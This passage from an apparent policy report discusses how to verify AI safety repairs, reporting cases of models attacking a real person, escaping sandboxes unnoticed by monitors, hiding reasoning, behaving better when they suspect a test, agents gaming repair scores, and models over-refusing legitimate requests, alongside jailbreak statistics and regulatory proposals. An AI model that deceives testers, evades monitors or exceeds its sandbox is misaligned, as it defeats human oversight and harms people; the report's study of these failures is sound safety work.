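| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but this was mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might try where an attack was easier.

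The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but AISI's researchers couldn't tell whether the newer Anthropic models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. The possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model would behave as intended, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs and much more often in the newer models' runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. AISI's caution seems right, because the rate fell as mentions of a test rose.

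A model that thinks the people and websites in an exercise are fake may attack them when it would have left real ones alone, which would distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overestimate what it would do on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues also returned to the original incident. They took the summary that Mythos 5 had of its own work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the target was a real person. In some runs they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

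With enough added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits adding such evidence. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An effectiveness check that only asked the model questions would have missed the problem.

Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued the attack in this reconstruction, despite its 0.3% rate in the other test. The reconstruction began with an attack already under way, and continuing it may have been easier than starting one. Anyone checking a repair should test both new situations and the one that caused the original incident. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked in either test, and its reasoning showed more awareness of alignment tests than that of earlier Anthropic models.

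Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported fewer escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what a model can reach (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1, the version in between, exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

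The simplest explanation for at least part of the large drop from 39% to 3.1% is a real improvement. However, in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on this result.

A simple worst-case calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at rate *r* when it thinks a situation is real. Testers will then see

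observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If *a* is 96%, an observed rate of 3.1% could mean that the model misbehaves in about 78% of the situations it takes to be real. That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or suspect a test without changing what it does.

Anthropic's own measure suits the calculation better. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal signals, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had affected a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. With *a* at 43%, the same calculation gives a true rate of about 5%, which would still be a large improvement on 39%.

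The gap between 5% and 78% comes entirely from different ways of measuring awareness. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates in which direction, or by how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a regulator would need that estimate to interpret the 3.1%. Anthropic does acknowledge that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

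### Watching models in real use

If a model behaves differently in tests, a checker could monitor it in real use instead. Companies often use a second AI model to read what the first one does and sometimes its written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

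In one experiment, AISI researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story by 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

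This is consistent with Anthropic's 3.1%, because AISI measured what a pre-release model with its safeguards off could do when told to escape, while Anthropic measured how often the model strayed during other work. Mythos 5.2 may leave its sandbox less often than Mythos 5 but be harder to catch when it does. However, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox makes monitoring more useful.

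Reading the model's reasoning helps less if the model can do the work without writing it down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in normal use.

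Monitoring is still worth doing because it covers far more situations than a test can. But a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence that a fix works than it was a year ago.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

The most thorough recent evidence that retraining can work comes from Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They had teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models, one kind at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and revealing private information. The models had about two billion to seven billion weights, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots.

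An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, a good way to discourage fixes that work on only some of the tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on the third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is about 32%. A method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall.

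The checks on unseen cases were better than in most studies of repairs:

- The agents never learned that a held-out test existed. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures.
- An auditing program called Petri held conversations of up to five turns designed to bring out the bad behaviour. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison.
- The researchers applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained.

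The Petri result is the least exposed to selection bias, because the researchers used the held-out test, but not Petri, to choose which methods to examine further.

The researchers confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. A company facing a repair deadline could be tempted to do the same, which is a reason to record every test and not just the last one.

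The checks for side effects were weaker. The researchers rejected a method for damaging the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions only if the damage was large enough to distinguish from the uncertainty in both scores. A method could therefore have passed despite doing smaller harm or harming a skill that nobody measured. In later experiments on larger models, the agents had to reduce all ten failures together, since correcting one can worsen another. In these experiments, the researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of tests. The condition on test awareness would be useful for any repair, because it stops a developer from getting a better score by teaching the model to recognise tests.

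The repairs were also partial. In experiments where the researchers tested the effect of removing parts of their set-up, the full versions closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap for sycophancy, so a problem described as "significantly reduced" can still mostly remain.

One experiment used a model closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method reached a safety score of 65% in the Petri audits with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that developing a decent repair for known, measurable failures could take days. A failure that nobody has yet learned to measure would take longer, because the agents needed a test to work from.

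### What researchers have shown in deployed models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or specially prepared. There are fewer experiments on deployed models, and their results have more possible explanations.

| Way a fix can fail | Evidence from large deployed models | Evidence only from small or artificial cases |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only the reported case | Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked in new scenarios but often continued the original attack | Training on one test failed to carry over to others |
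| Later training undoes it | Fine-tuning stripped GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards | "Unlearned" facts returned after retraining |
| It changes behaviour mainly in tests | Suspicion of a test made o3 and o4-mini behave better; its effect on Mythos 5.2 is unknown | Safety training left a planted flaw in place |
| It causes new harm | Fable 5's classifiers blocked innocent requests | Some training methods damaged small models' general abilities |

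The results for o3, o4-mini and the Mythos models make it a serious possibility that a developer's repair of a large deployed model could make it behave well in tests while it misbehaves as often as before in use. Nobody has shown that this has happened. To find out, a developer would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary work, before and after the repair, and let outsiders see both sets of results.

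The opposite claim is also unproven. No published experiment has fixed a large model in use, updated it as normal for a year and then measured the same flaw again with tests the model couldn't recognise.

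## How much testing it takes to show that a fix works

If a repaired model passes 299 independent tests without a failure, that is good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even that rate would allow 100 failures a day in a service that receives a million relevant requests a day. These numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use, which is often harder to ensure than running enough of them.

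### What a clean result supports

Suppose a fix still fails on a share *p* of relevant requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

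| Clean tests | Upper bound | Failures this allows per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |
| About 3 billion | One in a billion | 0.001 |

Common test sets are too small to catch rare flaws reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looks at AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in the set. A model that fails on 1% would have only a 0.5% chance, so the set works well for flaws that appear this often.

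The right number of tests also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a fix is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, and considers accepting a fix with the higher rate 100 times as bad as delaying one with the lower rate. Kaur calculates that the regulator should require 915 tests without a failure, or 92,097 if both failure rates were a hundred times lower.

A developer who wants to show that a repair halved the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, needs about 3,700 tests before the repair and the same number after it. Even with that many tests, the developer would miss a real improvement of that size a fifth of the time.

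### Why "blocks 99%" is incomplete

Attackers can try more than once. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts gives an attacker about a 10% chance of success in ten attempts and 63% in 100. To keep the chance of success in 100 attempts below 5%, the filter could let through only about 1 attempt in 1,950. A checker would need about 5,800 tests in which nothing got through to show that the rate is that low.

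The harm from one success matters just as much. A 1% miss rate is good for a spam filter but not for a filter meant to block requests for help with a biological weapon. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after repairing Fable 5 covers both the number of retries and the abilities an attacker gains. A developer that publishes a block rate should publish both with it. The developer can also limit attempts, for example by suspending an account after five blocked requests, though a determined attacker will open more accounts.

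Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks hiding instructions in material a model reads succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figures for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. Some attacks probably had a good chance of succeeding, while others had almost none however often the attacker repeated them.

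Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation to forecast attack success rates in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In their model, the share of harmful requests still unanswered after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A curve of this shape through the last two Opus 4.5 figures gives a success rate of about 79% at 1,000 attempts, though two points are little data for a forecast.

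In one comparison, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. A checker who tests each prompt only once could therefore pick the wrong fix. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test, so that testers can't stop when the results look good.

An attacker may only need to repeat a plain request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was sent 10,000 times. In a smaller experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model gave at least one harmful answer to about 42% of 50 requests within 100 repeats.

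### When tests are worth less than their number

Twenty-five rewordings of one prompt are not 25 independent tests, because a model that handles one will usually handle the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the tests come in families of *m* similar prompts, and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the checker divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here is what that does to 3,000 clean tests in 120 families of 25:

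| Correlation within a family | Independent tests this is worth | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 882 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 231 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

The correction is approximate, and a clean run contains no failures from which to estimate the correlation. A dental study, *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, had this problem and gave bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Someone checking an AI fix could do the same, but it would be better to use more families with fewer prompts in each. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make assessments of safety software "extremely optimistic".

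Repeating a test many times doesn't show whether a fix works on kinds of requests that nobody tried. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface instead, the attack succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 57% of the time, even with safeguards on. The 200 failed attempts support a success rate below 1.5% in the coding environment, but they don't measure the rate in the graphical interface.

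Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a harmful question. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When they asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the chance was 28%.

The remedy is to list the families of variants, such as other wordings, languages and products, and test a separate sample from each. With ten families, 299 clean tests in each would support a rate below 1% for any single family. But any of the ten could pass by luck, so 95% confidence in all of them together requires 528 clean tests in each. Some tests should also come from real requests. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries, although those were ordinary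 queries and don't show what real attackers ask.

A developer who has seen the tests can fit the fix to them, even unintentionally. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out tests under controlled access. Anthropic says that its alignment tests for Claude Opus 5 generally avoided the prompts, tools and detailed scenarios used in training. That helps, but the company still wrote both the tests and the training material.

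Secret tests don't stop a developer from resubmitting a fix until it passes by luck. A fix that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests. If the developer submits it 14 times, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once, even with new tests each time. The checker should therefore record every submission and ask for more evidence after a failure.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use a calculation that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997 to show how much more testing is needed after a failure. If an assessor with no prior opinion of some software wants to be 99% sure that it will handle its next 46 tasks, it must first complete 4,602 tasks without failing. If it fails once and the maker repairs it, Littlewood and Wright found it more cautious to keep the failure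 in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. This raises the total to 9,229 tasks. Salako and Muhammad's method, which assumes less about the software in advance, requires several times as many. Assuming that a repair did nothing underrates a good one, but it is reasonable when the developer's previous fix has failed.

Fixes need a different kind of test against attackers who learn from each failure. When an expert makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Several teams should therefore attack separately, without sharing results. They should also attack the unrepaired model, because if a team can't break the old version, its failure to break the new one is no evidence that the fix works. If a team would succeed 90% of the time against a flawed model and 10% of the time against a sound one,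 one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. If the team would succeed 85% of the time even against a sound model, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

Even so, Willison (2026) warns that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

Running more tests doesn't help much if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result, as recent models may do. It could pass a thousand tests for that reason alone, whether or not the fix works. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues more generally that an assessor has to rule out the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. The best available remedy is to monitor real use. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less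 than 0.01% of the outputs checked. A few thousand tests would probably have missed behaviour that rare.

Monitors also miss some failures. If a monitor catches a share *s* of failures and finds none in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(*s* × *n*), so the bound doubles if the monitor catches only half of them. The checker can estimate *s* by planting known failures. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial before trusting a count of zero.

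### Estimating failures too rare to see

Sampling alone is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a one-in-a-billion failure rate this way would take about three billion runs without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from small samples.

Angell and colleagues make the failures common on purpose. They adjust a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it:

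estimated rate = average of [*h* × *P*(original) ÷ *P*(unsafe)].

Here *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and each *P* is a model's probability of giving that answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. But it needs access to the model's weights, so an outside checker would need the developer's help. It also relies on an AI judge that can make mistakes, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason in writing before answering.

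In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour on a single try, and found that the highest probabilities rose predictably as they added more prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning but too rough to decide whether a fix passes, since a tenfold error could mean 1,000 failures a day instead of 100. The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

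*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries to estimate the rates of failures as rare as one in a billion. For now, such methods are better for finding the prompts that most need testing than for deciding whether to accept a fix.

Some flaws may be so rare and so harmful that no practical amount of testing can show they are fixed. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, seeing no failures is only weak evidence about flaws rarer than about 1 in 70,000. The developer then needs another kind of evidence or has to restrict who can use the model.

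### How long to watch, and why an update restarts the clock

Suppose a flaw has been returning once a year on average, at random times. If a new fix changed nothing, the chance of *t* years without a recurrence would be e^(−*t*), or 37% for one year, 14% for two and 5% for three. It takes about three years without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the flaw now returns less than once a year on average. For a flaw that used to return every month, three months would be enough. By the same calculation, the five years in Schering-Plough's consent decree would be long enough for a fault that used to return about every 20 months.

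A period with no reports of a flaw is weak evidence that the fix works if few people used the model or nobody looked for the flaw. If updates bring a flaw back, the number of updates matters more than the number of days. According to the figures in *R-BED* (2026), 29 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 10%. If each update counts as one trial, then at five updates a year, the pace of GPT-4o's first year, it would take almost six years to show that fewer than one update in ten brings the flaw back.

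Testing has to start again after an update because the earlier tests were run on a different model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking hidden instructions, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. It adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable regressions. An update can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

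No single version of a model that changes five times a year will last long enough to have a three-year record. But a checker can test each new version for the flaw within days and keep a separate, longer record of how often the developer lets old flaws return. That record can continue across versions, unless the developer changes its training so much that the record is of little use for predicting future lapses.

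### A specimen acceptance test

Suppose a chatbot refuses to reveal private people's home addresses, except when the user claims to be a courier with a damaged label. The developer retrains the model and adds a filter. A checker could set this test, with stricter limits for a more harmful flaw:

| Part | What the checker does | Result needed | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported case | Sends the courier prompt 2,995 times, in separate conversations | No address revealed | Below 0.1% per attempt |
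| Variants | Sends 528 prompts from each of ten families, three of them unknown to the developer | No address revealed | Below 1% in every family |
| Adaptive attacks | Has five separate teams make 100 attempts each on the old and new versions | At least four teams break the old version and none breaks the new one | Teams able to find the flaw no longer can |
| Old flaws | Sends 299 new prompts for each flaw fixed earlier | No failures | Below 1% for each flaw |
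| Wrongly refused requests | Sends 1,000 harmless requests, such as for the addresses of shops and public offices | At most 38 refusals | Below 5% |
| Real use | Monitors 300,000 relevant conversations, with a monitor that catches at least half of planted failures | None found | Below 1 in 50,000 |

Monitoring can start only once the fix is in use, so the checker should accept the fix provisionally until then. The adaptive attacks give the weakest statistical evidence, because after five failed campaigns, the next team could still have up to a 45% chance of success. The bounds for the variants are too low if the prompts in a family are close copies of each other. If an AI judge marks the answers and misses half of the failures, the true bounds are twice as high, so people should check a sample of its marks.

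A test this strict can also reject a good fix. A model that reveals an address in only 1 of 10,000 attempts would fail one of the first two parts more than half the time. The checker can reduce this risk by running more tests and allowing one failure. One failure in 473 tests, for example, supports a rate below 1% about as well as none in 299. The checker has to choose this rule before seeing the results.

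After each update, the checker should repeat everything with new prompts, except the courier prompt, which should stay exactly the same. Once the fix passes, the courier flaw goes on the list of old flaws that every later version must be tested for.

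## How deadlines, checks and penalties could be designed

A good acceptance test shows whether a repair works, but somebody still has to set deadlines, run the test and decide what happens if the model fails. Fable 5, Grok and GPT-4o each went through only some of these steps. Much of the evidence on how to design the rest comes from drug approval, banking and pollution control.

### What carries over from drug factories

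A drug plant can get worse without anybody deciding to change it, because equipment wears out, trained staff leave and people stop following tedious procedures. A model's weights, by contrast, stay the same until somebody changes them.

However, almost everything around the weights changes. The developer releases an update, a customer connects the model to a new tool, or an attacker thinks of a new kind of prompt. The developer knows about its own updates and can retest the fix after each one. Attackers don't announce their progress, so a fix against misuse also needs surprise checks at irregular intervals, even if the model hasn't changed.

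| | Drug factory | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Why a fix fails later | Wear, staff turnover, fading care | Updates, new tools and uses, better attacks |
| Quick containment | Stopping production, recalling batches | Filter, rollback or restricted access |
| Repeating a test | Takes another visit | Often cheap once somebody has written the test |
| Keeping the faulty version for comparison | Rarely possible | Easy |
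| How a fault escapes the checker | The company prepares for an announced visit | The model recognises the test |

Factory records are therefore a poor guide to how many days an AI company needs, but they are more useful for predicting how companies and regulators will behave. An AI company that proposes its own deadline, pays its own certifier and expects inspectors to come back late faces the same temptations as an eye-drop manufacturer in that position.

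### Three dates instead of one

Containment, the root-cause repair and the effectiveness check should have separate deadlines because they depend on different things. How quickly the developer must contain the flaw should depend on how dangerous it is, and the time allowed for removing the cause should depend on how difficult the repair is. How long somebody watches for the flaw's return should depend on how often it appeared before the fix.

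Developers know most about how long retraining takes, so it makes sense to let them propose the repair date, as drug companies do, up to a maximum that the regulator sets in advance.

Setting the containment date requires some agreement on how dangerous a flaw is. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four questions.

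| Part of the score | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
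| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically level 0. People can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, or because the flaw will take a long time to patch.

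The severity of a jailbreak can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be level 0.

The scale might not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because presumably Anthropic would have scored the technique zero for capability gain and officials would have scored it much higher. But it would have made the argument more precise, and the two sides could at least have agreed on which experiment to run.

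Adding the scores can understate a severe risk. A secret jailbreak that takes great skill to use and works only for crippling a power grid would score low on three of the four questions. Whoever does the scoring could raise the level, but that may be the developer. A rule for deadlines should give any jailbreak with an extreme capability gain the shortest deadline, whatever its other scores, and require a new score if somebody publishes the technique.

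The scale also doesn't fit flaws that involve no attacker, such as sycophancy or an agent that deletes a database. For those, it would make more sense to ask how many people the flaw could hurt, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

The draft also leaves most of the dates open. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, but it doesn't say how long confirmation may take. A regulator could fix this by counting the deadline from when the report arrives and, if the severity rating is disputed, using the higher rating until the dispute ends.

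If containment and repair have separate deadlines, a flaw that is slow to patch can be given a higher level for containment without shortening the time allowed for repair. Faster containment makes sense because people would otherwise be exposed for longer, but it would be absurd to demand a faster repair because the repair is slow.

### Temporary fixes that expire

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has a rule to stop temporary fixes to mathematical models from becoming permanent. It applies to models that financial institutions use for work such as pricing and rating. CBUAE's *Remediation Process* requires an institution that finds a severe fault to apply a temporary correction at once, such as a cautious adjustment to the model's results. The correction must have an expiry date.

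The institution should aim to finish the permanent repair within six months. If it doesn't, it has to tell its board and the central bank. The absolute limit is 12 months after it identified the fault. Limits are shorter where faults do damage faster. For example, the central bank expects institutions to repair pricing models within weeks.

These rules set two time limits that start at different points. The institution's own repair period starts only when a committee has agreed what the fault is and how severe it is, so a long argument doesn't reduce the time available for repairs. The 12-month limit starts on the day the institution identifies the fault, so time spent arguing counts towards it. An AI regulator should also start the deadline when the fault is identified, since developers and officials can argue about severity for weeks.

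A safeguard classifier should keep running after its expiry date, but the developer should no longer be allowed to rely on it alone. The developer would then have to show a lasting repair, switch off the affected feature, or apply for an extension and pass a new test. Copying the expiry rule literally, so that the classifier switched itself off, would be dangerous because users would lose their protection whenever the developer was late.

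Extensions have to be possible because a classifier is sometimes the best fix available. But it is much better to decide publicly, on a known date and based on new tests, whether to keep the classifier than to leave it in place because everyone has forgotten about it.

### Do deadlines make people careless?

The FDA has deadlines for reviewing new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

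The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five safety warnings but said the FDA's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the most serious type of warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change them noticeably.

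*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of a review and later warnings or withdrawals. They found more later warnings among drugs with priority review, which has a shorter deadline, but these drugs may also differ in other ways. One of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli, was an FDA economist who had challenged the original study.

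Removing the deadlines might not stop the rushing. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia came in December, more than double the average for other months. They knew of no regulator with a formal year-end target. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including more deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for the disease and other differences between drugs. They couldn't measure how much patients gained from getting a drug sooner, so the rush may not have been harmful overall.

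The evidence on formal deadlines is mixed, but it is reasonable to worry that someone checking an AI repair may pass a weak fix to finish on time. The worry applies most directly to checkers because these studies are about officials who approve products, not the companies that fix them. The simplest protection is that a missed checking date never counts as a pass, and the temporary measures stay in place until the checker has finished.

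Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review for some drugs approved during busy periods, before they get final approval. A regulator could do the same with AI fixes accepted close to a deadline. Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter's team recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines. Keeping important dates away from the end of the year would also help. The White House accord gives companies until 31 December to hire an auditor, which is a poor choice if auditors also try to finish pending work before the holidays.

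### Who should check the repair?

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and logs | Knows the model best | None |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Depends on the contract | Varies | Weak if the developer can choose and replace it |
| Government laboratory | Can be deep, by law or agreement | High at the best ones | Good towards the company, less so towards politicians |
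| Outside researchers | Usually only the public product | Varies widely, but includes expert attackers | Good, unless they hope for work from the developer |

The developer has the best access, so it has to run the largest tests. It should publish the number of attempts and the results on variants. But it shouldn't be the only one checking the fix, because it has a product to sell.

Paid auditors would be more useful if the regulator chose them and billed the developer, as the EU's AI Office can already do when a company has broken the rules. The regulator should also rotate them, as the study of medical-device inspections suggests.

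Government laboratories are probably the best place to keep held-out tests. The UK's AISI has tested models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary researcher can't do. But a government in a public fight with a company may want its laboratory to reach a particular result. Publishing the method and results would make that pressure easier to spot.

Outside researchers need little access to expose an incomplete fix, as the reporters who retested Grok showed, but they have almost no power to make a company act. Even Adam Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A regulator could give the person who found a flaw the right to attack the fix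 before the case closes.

### Closing a case and reopening it

The regulator should decide when a case is closed, using evidence from all these checkers. If the developer decided, it could close the case straight after the containment stage.

Regulators can be slow, as the records of the FDA's foreign inspections show, and a developer shouldn't be penalised for their delays. The regulator therefore needs its own time limit. If it misses the limit, any daily fines should stop, but the protective measures should stay in place.

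Another danger is that the regulator gets too close to the company. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party also takes part. Publishing a closing statement with the test results would let researchers, customers and rival companies challenge the decision.

A closed case should reopen under its old number if:

- the original failure returns in any version of the product
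- a variant with the same root cause appears
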